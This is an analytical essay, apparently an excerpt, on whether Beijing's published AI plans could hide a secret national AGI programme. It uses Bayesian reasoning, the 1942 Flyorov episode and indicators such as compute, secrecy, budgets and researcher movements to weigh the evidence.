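Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, has raised the concern that Beijing's public focus on AI applications could mask a different aim. The concern is reasonable because a government hiding an AGI programme would publish almost the same plans as a government without one.

If China's published plans do not mention a national AGI drive, that is good evidence against an open drive but almost useless as evidence against a secret one. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent chance of an open drive, 10 per cent of a secret one and 80 per cent of neither. Suppose also that the plans would not mention a drive 10 per cent of the time if it were open and 90 per cent of the time if it were secret. If there were no drive, the plans would not mention one 80 per cent of the time, because officials sometimes promise things they are not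 doing. After finding no mention, the reader should lower the chance of an open drive to about 1 per cent, and raise the chance of a secret one to about 12 per cent and of neither to about 86 per cent.

This slight increase does not justify treating silence as suspicious. If a missing reference to AGI raises a reader's estimate of a secret programme, finding a reference must lower it, so a reader who is more alarmed in both cases is not using the evidence.

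Observers can learn more from silence when it replaces earlier openness. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Chinese AI researchers have so far kept publishing detailed papers, so a sudden gap in their work would deserve more attention than any omission from a State Council document.

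China's chip industry is a more recent example. Chan told Congress that the policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI", but described their work on semiconductors as "Manhattan Project-like". The public part of this work includes the chip fund and a call for "extraordinary measures" in the current Five-Year Plan. In December 2025 Reuters revealed that a secret, high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machines that China cannot buy abroad. One engineer recruited to the project had received an identity card in a false name. No published plan would have led a reader to the laboratory, but the project needed foreign-trained engineers and specialised parts, and people talked about it.

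### What would separate the two explanations?

The most useful evidence would be something that a crash programme needs and ordinary industrial policy doesn't. It could be found in computing power, secrecy, budgets or people.

| Evidence | Sign of a crash programme | Position in late 2026 | Another reason it might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state takes the best chips for one project | Companies run their own data centres | Cheaper computing for small firms |
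| Secrecy | Top laboratories stop releasing models and papers | Releases continue; export controls proposed | Profit, or fear of copying |
| Budgets | Large, lasting funds for AGI alone | Broad AI and chip funds; no known AGI budget | Ordinary research funding |
| People | Leading researchers leave companies and public life | They work for rival firms and speak at conferences | Limits on travel to protect know-how |

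Computing power is the hardest of these to hide, because large clusters need buildings, electricity and chips from a few suppliers. But it is easy to misread. If the government adopts the 2-trillion-yuan data centre plan that Bloomberg reported in June, state telecoms companies will control far more computing power, which they could use to train one giant model or to sell cheap computing to thousands of factories. Observers could tell which by looking at who gets to use the chips. According to Graylin, China's most advanced models still depend largely on Nvidia hardware that laboratories use through partners abroad. A secret national programme would be unlikely to rely on machines in other countries, where foreign governments could find them or switch them off.

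A budget's purpose matters as much as its size. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the money covers robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as chips and data. The same sum given to a single laboratory with no product to sell would be far harder to explain as industrial policy.

The movement of people may be the earliest sign of an AGI programme. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That shows that officials value what these people know, but they would value it even without an AGI programme. It would be stronger evidence if Yao and some of his counterparts at other companies left their jobs within a few months of each other without saying where they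 were going.

Several moderate signs together can be stronger evidence than any phrase in a plan. If all four appeared, and each was only twice as likely with a programme as without, they would raise the probability of a programme from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, provided the signs were independent. They may not be. Tighter American export controls could push Beijing to pool its chips, restrict its models and keep its researchers at home all at once, even if it had not decided to race.

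These signs are also more useful for detecting an American-style programme than a Chinese alternative. The brain-inspired and embodied research that CSET describes needs fewer chips and looks from outside like robotics or neuroscience. To detect that work, an analyst would have to track whether Zhu's institute or the Wuhan platform grows from a research group into an organisation with thousands of staff, and whether its scientists still publish their findings.
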